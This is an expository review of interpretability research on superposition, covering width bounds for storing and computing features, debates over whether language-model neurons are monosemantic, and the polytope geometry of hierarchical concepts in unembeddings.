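Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same network on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. At this scale the individual polytopes hardly matter. A model that treats the directions of the stored features as nearly random, with squared overlaps of about 1/n, predicts both the loss and the number of features stored. Similarly, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, found that their network formed pentagons when each feature was active a quarter of the time, but when each was active one time in a thousand, they found no clean geometry, only an upper limit on the overlaps.

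The narrow networks that Guo and colleagues tested stored some features as directions of substantial length and gave the rest almost no length, even though nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. The proportion of features stored rose smoothly with width until, at a critical width, the networks stored every feature. In the two-feature case, by contrast, the switch was sudden. The stored features outnumbered the dimensions at every width tested, so even the networks that dropped features were using superposition.

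The critical width is the width at which dropping all the features and storing them all give similar errors. Let m be the number of features, k the average number active, and n the width. If the network drops all the features, its error is proportional to k and does not depend on n. If it stores them all, interference causes an error proportional to k² log(m/k)/n. The two errors are similar when n is of the order of k log(m/k), which for 50 active features out of 10,000 is 265, ignoring a constant factor. Above the critical width, the loss falls in proportion to 1/n. When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, the common ones got directions first and took up more space. This raised the critical width but lowered the loss.

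### Storing features and reading them linearly

The expression k log(m/k) also appears in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a list of numbers that are mostly zero from a few measurements. Its central theorem implies that a layer with a width of this order can store m features so that a decoder recovers every combination of k active ones exactly. The decoder finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce h. It must solve an optimisation problem for every input, whereas a neuron in the next layer just takes one dot product.

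Garg and colleagues therefore asked how wide the layer must be if a dot product has to recover each of m features. The error on every feature must be at most ε whenever at most k features are active, with values between −1 and 1. They prove that a width of order k² log m is enough, and that no arrangement can do much better, because the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k).

The first half of the proof uses random directions. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, then k active features disturb a readout by less than k × ε/k = ε, even if all the overlaps have the same sign. Overlaps between random directions shrink as 1/√n, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. The factor log m comes from keeping all of the roughly m²/2 pairs below the limit at once.

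The other half is harder, because the readout vectors may differ from the directions that store the features. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the storage directions are nearly parallel to one another, as are all the readout vectors, and yet every readout works. They therefore study the table of dot products between every readout vector and every storage direction, rather than just counting how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into the space. If the readouts work, the diagonal entries are close to 1. But h has only n entries, so the table has rank at most n, and n of its rows determine all the others. By a 2003 theorem of Noga Alon, such a table must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal, and so must the part of the table that belongs to any large enough subset of features. A counting argument then shows that some readout has at least 2k sizeable off-diagonal entries.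 At least k of these have the same sign, and an input that activates those k features produces more interference than ε.

They also prove that adding an offset and a ReLU to the readout doesn't reduce the required width by more than a constant factor. The ReLU made a great difference in the two-feature example, where the readout still failed when both features were active but scored well because that input was rare. Garg and colleagues' guarantee has to hold for every allowed input, however rare. Increasing functions such as the ReLU never reverse the order of two values, so if an input with the feature gives a lower dot product than some input without it, the ReLU can't make the first input's readout higher than the second's.

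Suppose 100 of a million features are active. With natural logarithms and no constants, k log(m/k) is about 920 and k² log m is about 138,000, or 150 times as much. These figures show how the two requirements grow and are not suitable for designing a network. The constant in the random construction is 4/ε², so an error of 0.5 would take 2.2 million dimensions, more than the million needed to give every feature its own. The lower bound doesn't cover this example either, because for these values of m and k it applies only to errors above 2.24, which is more than the largest possible value of a feature. Garg and colleagues focus mainly on much sparser inputs, in which k is of the order of log m, or about 14 here.

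The requirement is also much stricter than a network is likely to need. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes one set of k active features, draws the directions at random, and asks only that all the readouts be accurate with probability 1 − δ. Without other noise, a width of

(2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

is then enough. For the same million features, 100 of them active, an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1 per cent, this comes to about 15,300.

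The improvement from k² to k comes from the signs of the overlaps. In the worst case, all the overlaps have the same sign, and the interference is k times a typical overlap. When the features are chosen without regard to their directions, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, and the interference grows only as √k. The required width grows as the square of the interference, so it grows as k. Vompa's simulations, with up to 24 active features out of as many as 4,096, agreed well with a more exact version of this calculation when failures were rare.

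Vompa's guarantee covers any one set of features but not all sets at once, so any particular choice of directions may still misread some combinations. It also assumes that the directions are independent of which features occur together, which is unlikely after training. In Vompa's example, if "Christmas" and "December" have similar directions, each helps a readout detect the other in ordinary text, but a text about Christmas in July may be harder to read. An attacker can also search for combinations that the readout gets wrong. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed in their toy networks, vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input more than tripled.

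### Computing with superposed features

The toy network only copies its input, but a layer in a language model also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "in French and about dogs" from "in French" and "about dogs". Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), proved the first lower bounds on how large a network must be to do this when the inputs, the neurons and the outputs are all in superposition.

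One of Adler and Shavit's tasks is to compute q AND features, each of which is 1 when two particular inputs are both 1. Storing the q answers takes a width of only the order of log q, provided that few are active at once. Computing them takes more width if the same network layout must be able to output the answers in any order, depending on its weights. There are q! possible orders, so the weights must hold about q log q bits to specify one. A layer of width n has n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, n must be at least of the order of √(q log q). Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this bound, with a width of the order of √q log q, when at most two inputs are active. For a million AND features, ignoring constants, storing the answers takes about 14 dimensions and computing them takes at least about 3,700. *Compressed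 Computation* (2025), a study of small networks that compute ANDs, infers from this gap that models probably face strong pressure to fit their computation into as few neurons as possible.

The bound applies to a layout that must handle every ordering, and a single fixed task can need a much smaller network. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and others that computes the ANDs of all pairs of m features. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it is active only if at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of a given pair, one averages the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both features. The proven width grows only as log⁸ m, which is slower than any positive power of m. For a million features, though, log⁸ m is about 25 billion in base 2, so the theorem is of little use for networks of realistic size.

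The same work shows that suitable random one-layer networks already make all the pairwise ANDs linearly readable. So even if a probe can read "in French and about dogs" from a language model, the model may never have learned to compute that conjunction. Only a comparison with random weights can rule this out.

Whether training finds such circuits is a separate question. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its features. A separate circuit for each feature would need two neurons, one for each sign, but when the features were rare, the network shared its neurons among them. Braun and others (2025) later trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. It beat a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat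 and others then showed that the target also included a linear mixture of the features, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixture.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), repeated the experiment without the mixture. With squared error, their network again served half the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it spread its errors almost evenly over all of them. A single error of 1 adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of 0.1 under the square, but as much as ten thousand under the fourth power, so the fourth power penalizes ignoring a feature much more heavily. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity to the neurons of another, the strongest output moved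 to the second feature in every pair they tried. This is good evidence that the network computes in superposition, although its outputs were about a fifth too small. Squared error was enough to produce superposition in Elhage and colleagues' copying task, so results about storage do not automatically carry over to computation.

### Interference in the weights

Superposition complicates a network's weights as well as its activations. In the two-feature example, W is the row (1, −1), and the product WᵀW gives the effective weight from each input feature to each output:

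| | From f₁ | From f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| To the estimate of f₁ | 1 | −1 |
| To the estimate of f₂ | −1 | 1 |

The task is only to copy each feature, which requires 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The two entries of −1 exist because the features share a dimension. Olah and colleagues call such entries *interference weights*. These weights affect the output, since an active f₂ lowers the readout of f₁, but they don't help with the task. Anyone trying to work out the network's algorithm from this table would have to know to ignore them.

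Olah and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting points, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The weights needed for the task were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The researchers then gave a network a harder task, multiplying its input by a random matrix, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. The two kinds of weights now overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not separate them. The same overlap seems to occur in a small language model the group had studied earlier.

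Removing one weight at a time and measuring the change in the loss would be more reliable, but the number of weights grows as the square of the number of features. Ten million features would have a hundred trillion weights between them. Some estimates that need less computation looked promising in the toy networks. Olah and colleagues describe their note as very preliminary, but they suggest that interference weights may be the main obstacle to explaining how a whole model works. Their group designed its attribution graphs, which trace the computation for only one prompt, largely to avoid this problem.

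### From toy networks to language models

All the toy results depend on knowing the features. Elhage and colleagues chose them, usually made them independent, and rewarded the network for preserving each one. Language models are trained to predict the next token, which does not directly reward preserving a feature that doesn't help with that prediction. Language also has strongly correlated features, and nobody has a complete list of them. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

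A direct test for superposition in a language model would start with a list of features that researchers had justified without the method under test. They would then choose a type of decoder and an acceptable error, count how many of the features the decoder recovers from one layer, and compare that count with the layer's width. Shi and colleagues found no such count for any trained network. The number of directions in a sparse autoencoder, such as 16,384, cannot serve as the count because the researcher chooses it before training.

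The indirect evidence is suggestive at best. Shi and colleagues describe work by Liu and others, who compared language models of different widths and found that the loss fell roughly as the width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. This is close to the toy model's prediction of −1 for networks that store every feature. But the analysis treats each token as a feature and examines only the last matrix, which turns the residual stream into scores for the next token, and not the layers before it. A matching exponent also does not show that interference causes the loss. The toy networks show that superposition can arise and when it helps, but researchers may still have misdiagnosed it in real networks ("Whether single neurons in language models can be read directly").

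## Whether single neurons in language models can be read directly

The case for superposition in real networks began with InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. One of its neurons responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses this neuron as its first example of why single neurons make poor units of analysis. Nothing obvious connects cats with cars, so someone who sees the neuron fire doesn't know which of the two the network has detected.

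In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four others described a circuit from the same network in *Zoom In*. They traced the connections from a neuron that detects cars to later neurons that seemed to detect dogs. They concluded that the network had spread the car feature over neurons that detect unrelated things, and that neurons further on could recover it from the right combination. They introduced the term "superposition" for this, and Elhage and colleagues later built their toy networks to show how it could arise.

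Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. The median neuron scored 0 on their interpretability scale of 0 to 14, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In the same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used a language model to explain neurons, and about 1.7 per cent of them counted as interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata cites both results in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, where he argues that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence.

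Some early results were more encouraging. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used probes that could each read only a limited number of neurons. In early layers, small combinations of neurons represented many features in superposition, but in middle layers, some features seemed to have a dedicated neuron.

Bricken and colleagues also found that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain this, they imagine a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, exactly one of which is present in each text. Each feature determines the next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token.

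| The neuron fires on | Loss when it fires | Loss when it doesn't | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | ln 3 = 1.10 | ¾ × 1.10 = 0.82 |
| A or B | ln 2 = 0.69 | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0.69 |

A polysemantic neuron that fires on two features provides less information about A but more information overall, so training favours it. Pairing A with C or with D would give the same loss, so the example doesn't favour related pairs. In a real network, though, a neuron also has to detect its features from the outputs of earlier layers, and one set of weights can detect two features more easily if they are similar in those outputs. Cammarata's explanation of polysemantic neurons depends on something like this.

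### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

Cammarata, now at the interpretability startup Goodfire, had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. After going back to InceptionV1, he attributes the cat-and-car neuron to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). This could be tested by checking whether the neuron activates for V-shaped things that are neither cats nor cars, and whether it stays inactive for a cat or car with the V hidden.

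Cammarata also withdraws the car circuit as an example. He now thinks that ordinary generalization and composition explain the connections to the dog neurons, and that no later neuron uses the combination that supposedly carried the car feature. Hiding a feature is useful only if something later retrieves it, and he knows of no other published circuit that hides a feature and then retrieves it.

His main experiment concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where he and his colleagues had once found almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the new last layer easy to interpret. He therefore attributes the earlier result to architectural problems that made the late layers overflow, and to weak tools that made their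 neurons look even less coherent. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where the large ones had a neuron for each kind, but they did not combine unrelated things in one neuron.

Since size and data stayed fixed, this is good evidence that InceptionV1 did not have to be so messy, but weaker evidence against superposition in general. The network sorts images into 1,000 classes and its last layer has 1,024 channels, so that layer could give every class its own neuron. A language model handles far more concepts than any one of its layers has neurons. The small versions are more relevant to language models because they had too few neurons to keep everything separate, and they merged related things. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks were trained to reproduce every feature separately, which discouraged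 such merging.

Cammarata calls the pattern behind most of the remaining polysemanticity *recursive generalization*. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, then comes to respond to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. To an observer who saw only the finished neuron, the two triggers would seem unrelated. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 in its original form, which still has messy deep layers, and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find. They too came to respond to related features rather than arbitrary ones.

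A chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts, and people are good at finding such chains afterwards. Watching a neuron acquire its triggers in order during training, as Cammarata has done, is better evidence than a story about the finished neuron. A random baseline would strengthen that evidence. Researchers could mix texts that activate one neuron with texts that activate an unrelated neuron, and count how often raters still find a plausible path between them. If raters found paths for most of these fake neurons, finding one for a real neuron would be weak evidence of recursive generalization.

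Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. He counts each neuron's positive and negative *poles* separately, because a neuron in such a model can take values of either sign and may have a different job at each. Roughly 90 per cent of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

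These figures are not directly comparable with the scores from 2023 because the model, the tools and the standard of success have all changed. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the neurons themselves. Counting poles also makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81 per cent of neurons would have one main function at each pole, and the two functions could differ.

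*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also reports two objections from outside Goodfire. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the hard problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's inner workings. Potts's objection applies more to the essay, which Cammarata himself presents as a working hypothesis, than to the measurements that followed in November.

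### Sparse activity and modes in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides those measurements. Cammarata is a co-author, so the paper is not an independent check. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

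The neurons in these experts are more complicated than the ReLU neurons of the toy networks. Each has two lists of weights, g and u, with which it reads the residual stream h. Its activation is

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

SiLU(z) equals z/(1 + e^(−z)) and behaves like a smoothed ReLU. If g · h is 3 and u · h is 2, the activation a is 5.7. If g · h is −3 instead, SiLU returns −0.14 and the activation is only −0.28. The first factor therefore works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor sets the sign of the activation. The neuron adds a × w to the stream, where w is a fixed vector.

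Tigges and colleagues first tested how many of these activations the model needs. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence on later computation came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders, and that a circuit of about 100 neurons is enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement.

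Some of this sparsity would appear without any training, because the products of two varying numbers differ widely in size. If both factors were independent draws from a bell curve, the largest 7.8 per cent of the products would account for about 62 per cent of the total squared activation. SiLU increases the inequality by shrinking the product whenever the gate is negative. A fair comparison would rotate the activations at random before discarding the weak ones. The rotated values would roughly follow a bell curve, and the top 7.8 per cent would hold only about 38 per cent of the total. The share along the neuron axes should be well above that, but part of the difference would come from the multiplication rather than from training.

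Sparsity does not show that a neuron's strong activations have anything in common. To study whether they do, Tigges and colleagues traced which upstream neurons drive each firing and which downstream neurons use the output. They then grouped firings with similar circuits into clusters, called *modes*. Applied to the cat-and-car neuron, this method would test whether cats and cars activate it through the same V-shape detectors and affect the same later neurons. If so, the neuron has one mode, even if the images that activate it most strongly seem unrelated. If cats and cars activate it through different upstream neurons and have different effects on later ones, it has two modes.

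Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either a single mode or one whose causal effect far outweighed the others'. Others had a few modes. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but they claim that a neuron's important firings serve only a few functions, which a short description can cover.

A low count of modes could also come from a clustering method that merges clusters too readily, so the paper includes random-direction baselines. A random direction in a layer's neuron space is a weighted mixture of all its neurons. With 4,096 neurons, a typical weight is 1/√4096, or 1/64, so no neuron dominates and the direction's strongest activations should come from many unrelated combinations. If the neuron axes are special, random directions should need more modes or vaguer descriptions than neurons do.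 If both had equally few modes, the count would reflect the clustering method rather than the neurons.

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe them in words, and tested the descriptions. A judge model that read a description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. In the most demanding test, simulation, the researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that perfect guesses would have repaired.

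Simulation tests the causal claim directly, and 73 per cent is a strong result for a few lines of text. The 95 per cent is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a judge can tell a passage about Colorado from random text without knowing whether the neuron responds to Colorado, to western states or to mountains. Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false flags when a neuron fires rarely. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time in each direction. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so only about one flag in 54 would be right.

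### What neurons write

A neuron may be easier to understand from what it adds to the residual stream than from the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) study these outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Both worked at Anthropic, Shone as a fellow, so this study also comes from outside Goodfire. In one example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

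They tested their readings of neurons by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. This is consistent with older reports of polysemantic neurons, which described what makes a neuron fire rather than what it contributes. The John neuron would count as polysemantic under the old test but not the new one. Whether a hacker's tool and an apostle are one concept because they share a name is a matter of definition, but the next layer receives the same vector for both.

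Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers had doubted this because representations seemed to change from layer to layer, which would have made it hard to relate neurons in different layers. A stable meaning is consistent with the additive structure of the residual stream.

Facts were less compact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. So people can still read the code for a fact when it is distributed across many neurons. But even if someone understands every neuron involved, removing any one of them may have little effect.

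*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses neurons to detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons by what makes them fire and what they write, without any labelled examples. These neurons generally beat keyword search and similarity search as detectors, but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labels. A classifier can combine weak evidence from thousands of neurons, and it also learns from its labels where the researchers draw the line between harmful and harmless. This gap suggests that a few readable neurons leave out some of the information in the model, though it doesn't mean that the neurons' descriptions were wrong.

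Neurons did about as well as trained methods for steering models. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector with a gate, since it always adds the same vector, in an amount that depends on context. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that finetuning had put into a model. Evidence from neurons also suggests that most of the "unlearning" methods tested hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

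### Thresholds, concepts and datasets

Cammarata notes that the share of clean neurons depends heavily on how many weak activations one counts. In his audits, one neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people around him, while another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages and steam engines. When he counts only strong activations, about 97 per cent of neurons in the small samples he has examined most closely are free of arbitrary mixtures. He expects weak activations to add related things more often than unrelated ones, and advises against treating any single score as precise.

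His definition of "one thing" is also loose. A strict rater would count closely related idioms in two languages, one of his examples, as two things, while a lenient rater would count them as one. He doubts that this matters much and cares more about why things share a neuron. That is reasonable for explaining how neurons form, but a figure of 90 per cent means little until other raters get a similar figure using a definition fixed in advance.

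The sparsity result has had a closer check. Tigges and colleagues took it from a single model, so the group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each, they found how many neurons per token the model must keep if its loss may rise by 2.9 per cent. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The number of neurons nevertheless rose:

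| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the rise may come from the rule, because larger models have a lower loss, which makes a limit of 2.9 per cent of the loss stricter. Even so, accounting for one prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model to this accuracy requires considering 286,000 neurons.

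In the model they tested, Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent. They left untouched a shared expert that is always on. When inneratom-ai include it in the count, the same procedure keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the requirement to 12 per cent. The model is still sparse by this measure, though less so than the original figure implies.

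Expert neurons may also look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group had not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the router's choice depends much less on the token's identity, so the effect may be smaller there.

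All these results also depend on the text used. Shone and Dunlap cite 2021 work by Bolukbasi and others in which the explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. The blogger testingthewaters argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that interpretability is most valuable where a model does something nobody expected. The blogger asks for tests on other kinds of text, including patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, random gibberish, "glitch tokens" that provoke strange behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks.

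This objection matters because average loss can hide rare failures. If all the texts started with the same loss, and removing weak activations raised it by 58 per cent on one text in twenty and left the rest unchanged, the average would rise by only 2.9 per cent. Nothing suggests that the damage is this concentrated, but the average doesn't rule it out. Jailbreaks and gibberish are also the inputs most likely to produce combinations of neuron activations that no description covers.

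### Neurons and the residual stream

Even if neurons are free of superposition, the residual stream may not be. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that something like superposition compresses the stream but not the neurons. Her claim is about well-trained models close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

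The residual stream has to compress information much more than the neurons within a single layer do, because it carries the output of every layer and has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it.

Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In a layer of 8,192 neurons, a hundred features active at strength 1 along random directions would disturb one readout by about 0.11, which a network could tolerate. But if each of 50 layers added an independent error of that size and nothing removed it, the total error would reach about 0.78, compared with a signal of 1. A network could remove errors between layers, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile.

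The toy results mostly support her. Storing a million features takes far less width than computing with them, and small networks trained with squared error handled half their features properly instead of sharing neurons among all of them. However, the same kind of network did share neurons when trained on a different objective, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports superposition among the neurons of early layers. Her position may therefore hold for some layers but not others.

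Linsefors has one piece of evidence from a language model, in a paper she co-authored with Bushnaq, Braun and others. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits a model's weights into subcomponents with a method called VPD, and fewer MLP subcomponents remained in use than there are MLP neurons. If the neurons computed many more things than there are neurons, one would expect more subcomponents than neurons. However, the count depends on the method, which could have merged several small computations or missed them.

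The crowded residual stream limits what neuron descriptions can explain. Attention also writes to the stream, and descriptions of MLP neurons don't cover what it adds. Neurons also affect one another through the stream whenever the vector one writes overlaps with the weights a later one uses to read. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a token form about 40 billion pairs. Since they share a stream of only a few thousand dimensions, most pairs overlap slightly, and many of those overlaps may be interference weights that play no part in the model's algorithm. A researcher who labelled every neuron would still not know which overlaps matter. This may be the best reading of Hilton's pessimism, which is compatible with individual neurons being easy to describe.

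The meaning of a neuron's output may also depend on its strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that makes a model perform a different task at each of four strengths. He also found two vectors that each steer for one task but whose sum steers for an unrelated third. If neurons' output vectors behaved like this, "adds John" would be a poor description of a neuron, because doubling its activation might do something else entirely. Hewitt optimised his vectors to have these effects, and a neuron's vector may well behave more predictably. He replies that nobody has defined which vectors count as natural, and Shone and Dunlap's steering results show only that neuron vectors work at the strengths they tried.

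Other Goodfire research treats manifolds as the unit of interpretation ("What sparse autoencoders recover from curved structure"), whereas Tigges and colleagues mention manifolds as what the meaningful units might have been if few neurons had turned out to have identifiable roles. The two positions conflict only if a network must have a single kind of unit. An animal's place cells each have a simple description, and together they map the whole room. In a language model, one neuron might similarly respond to March and another to April, each with a short and accurate description, while the vectors they write lie next to each other on a ring. A researcher would need the ring to see the distances between the months, and would still need the neuron descriptions to learn which neurons put March in its place.

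## Animal categories as polytopes, and the random words that form them too

A list of each neuron's function does not show how concepts relate, for example that a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) proposed that language models represent such relations as right angles, and categories as polytopes. Critics then produced much the same pictures from emotions, nonsense categories and an untrained model.

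### Choosing what counts as a right angle

The proposal concerns only the last step of a language model. After the final layer, the model has a vector λ for the text so far. It also stores an *unembedding vector* γ for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product λ · γ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A token that scores 1 higher than another is e (about 2.7) times as likely to come next.

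Only the dot products between λ and the unembedding vectors affect the output, so the angles among the unembedding vectors are partly arbitrary. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. If we double the first entry of every unembedding vector and halve the first entry of every λ, all the scores stay the same, but the two tokens now have the vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is 0.6. Whether two concepts are perpendicular therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

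Park and colleagues make the choice with a *causal inner product*. An inner product is any rule that, like the dot product, defines lengths and angles. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change freely without the other, such as a word's language and the sex of the person it describes. A causal inner product makes causally separable concepts perpendicular.

They estimate it by *whitening* the unembedding vectors:

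g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average γ)

Whitening subtracts the average vector from each token's vector, then rescales the space along its principal components so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. If the tokens have a standard deviation of 3 along some component, it divides their centered coordinates on that component by 3. Ordinary dot products between the whitened vectors g(y) then serve as the causal inner product.

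When Park and colleagues subtracted the average but did not whiten the vectors, the right angles they had predicted did not appear. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) likewise reports that a sparse autoencoder found no meaningful features in the unembedding vectors until they were whitened. Whitening could be uncovering structure that was already there or producing it.

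### Concepts with a length, and the right angles that follow

Suppose we want adding a vector ℓ_animal to λ to make the next word more likely to be about an animal and change nothing else. This raises the score of each token y by ℓ_animal · g(y). If "dog" gained more than "cat", the odds between the two words would change, so every animal word has to gain the same amount, b. All other words must also share a single gain, which a suitable choice of origin makes zero.

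Park and colleagues give the concept a length by requiring the squared length of ℓ_animal to equal b. Earlier work had treated a concept only as a direction. With lengths, one can add and subtract concepts, and the vector for a contrast such as mammal versus bird is the difference between the two concept vectors.

Moving towards "animal" should not change the odds between mammals and birds either. From this requirement they derive four kinds of right angle:

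- animal is perpendicular to (mammal − animal)
- animal is perpendicular to (bird − mammal)
- (animal − plant) is perpendicular to (bird − mammal)
- (animal − organism) is perpendicular to (mammal − animal)

For instance, animal could be (2, 0, 0), mammal (2, 3, 0) and bird (2, 0, 3). Each child is its parent plus a perpendicular vector that refines it. Mammal and bird have a cosine similarity of 4/13, or about 0.31, because they share the animal part. The theory predicts that siblings in the hierarchy will be similar in this way.

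A category such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile} is then the *convex hull* of its members' vectors, the set of all their weighted averages with no negative weights. Park and colleagues show that if a model can give the members any mixture of probabilities, the hull is a simplex, meaning a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four and so on. If three members lay on a line, the model could not make one of them more likely without also changing the odds between the other two. A simplex with k members spans k − 1 dimensions, so five members would span four, whereas the toy networks squeezed five features into a pentagon in two dimensions.

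Earlier work had already given reason to expect simplices in trained networks. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes research on *neural collapse*, in which a classifier's final-layer representations of each category converge to one vertex of a simplex, and later research that found a similar structure in next-token prediction.

### Tests on 957 categories

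WordNet is a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy of kinds. Park and colleagues used all 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. Each category's word list includes the words from all the categories below it, so every word on the "mammal" list is also on the "animal" list.

To estimate a concept vector, Park and colleagues used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating labelled groups. It finds a direction along which the category's words have a large average and a small spread. The vector is scaled so that those words score 1 on average, whether or not they have anything in common, so it has to be tested on other words. When the researchers fitted each vector to 70 per cent of a category's words, the other 30 per cent scored close to 1 and random words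 scored close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the unseen words also scored close to 0. This is good evidence that the words in most WordNet categories share a component that is not specific to the words used to fit the vector.

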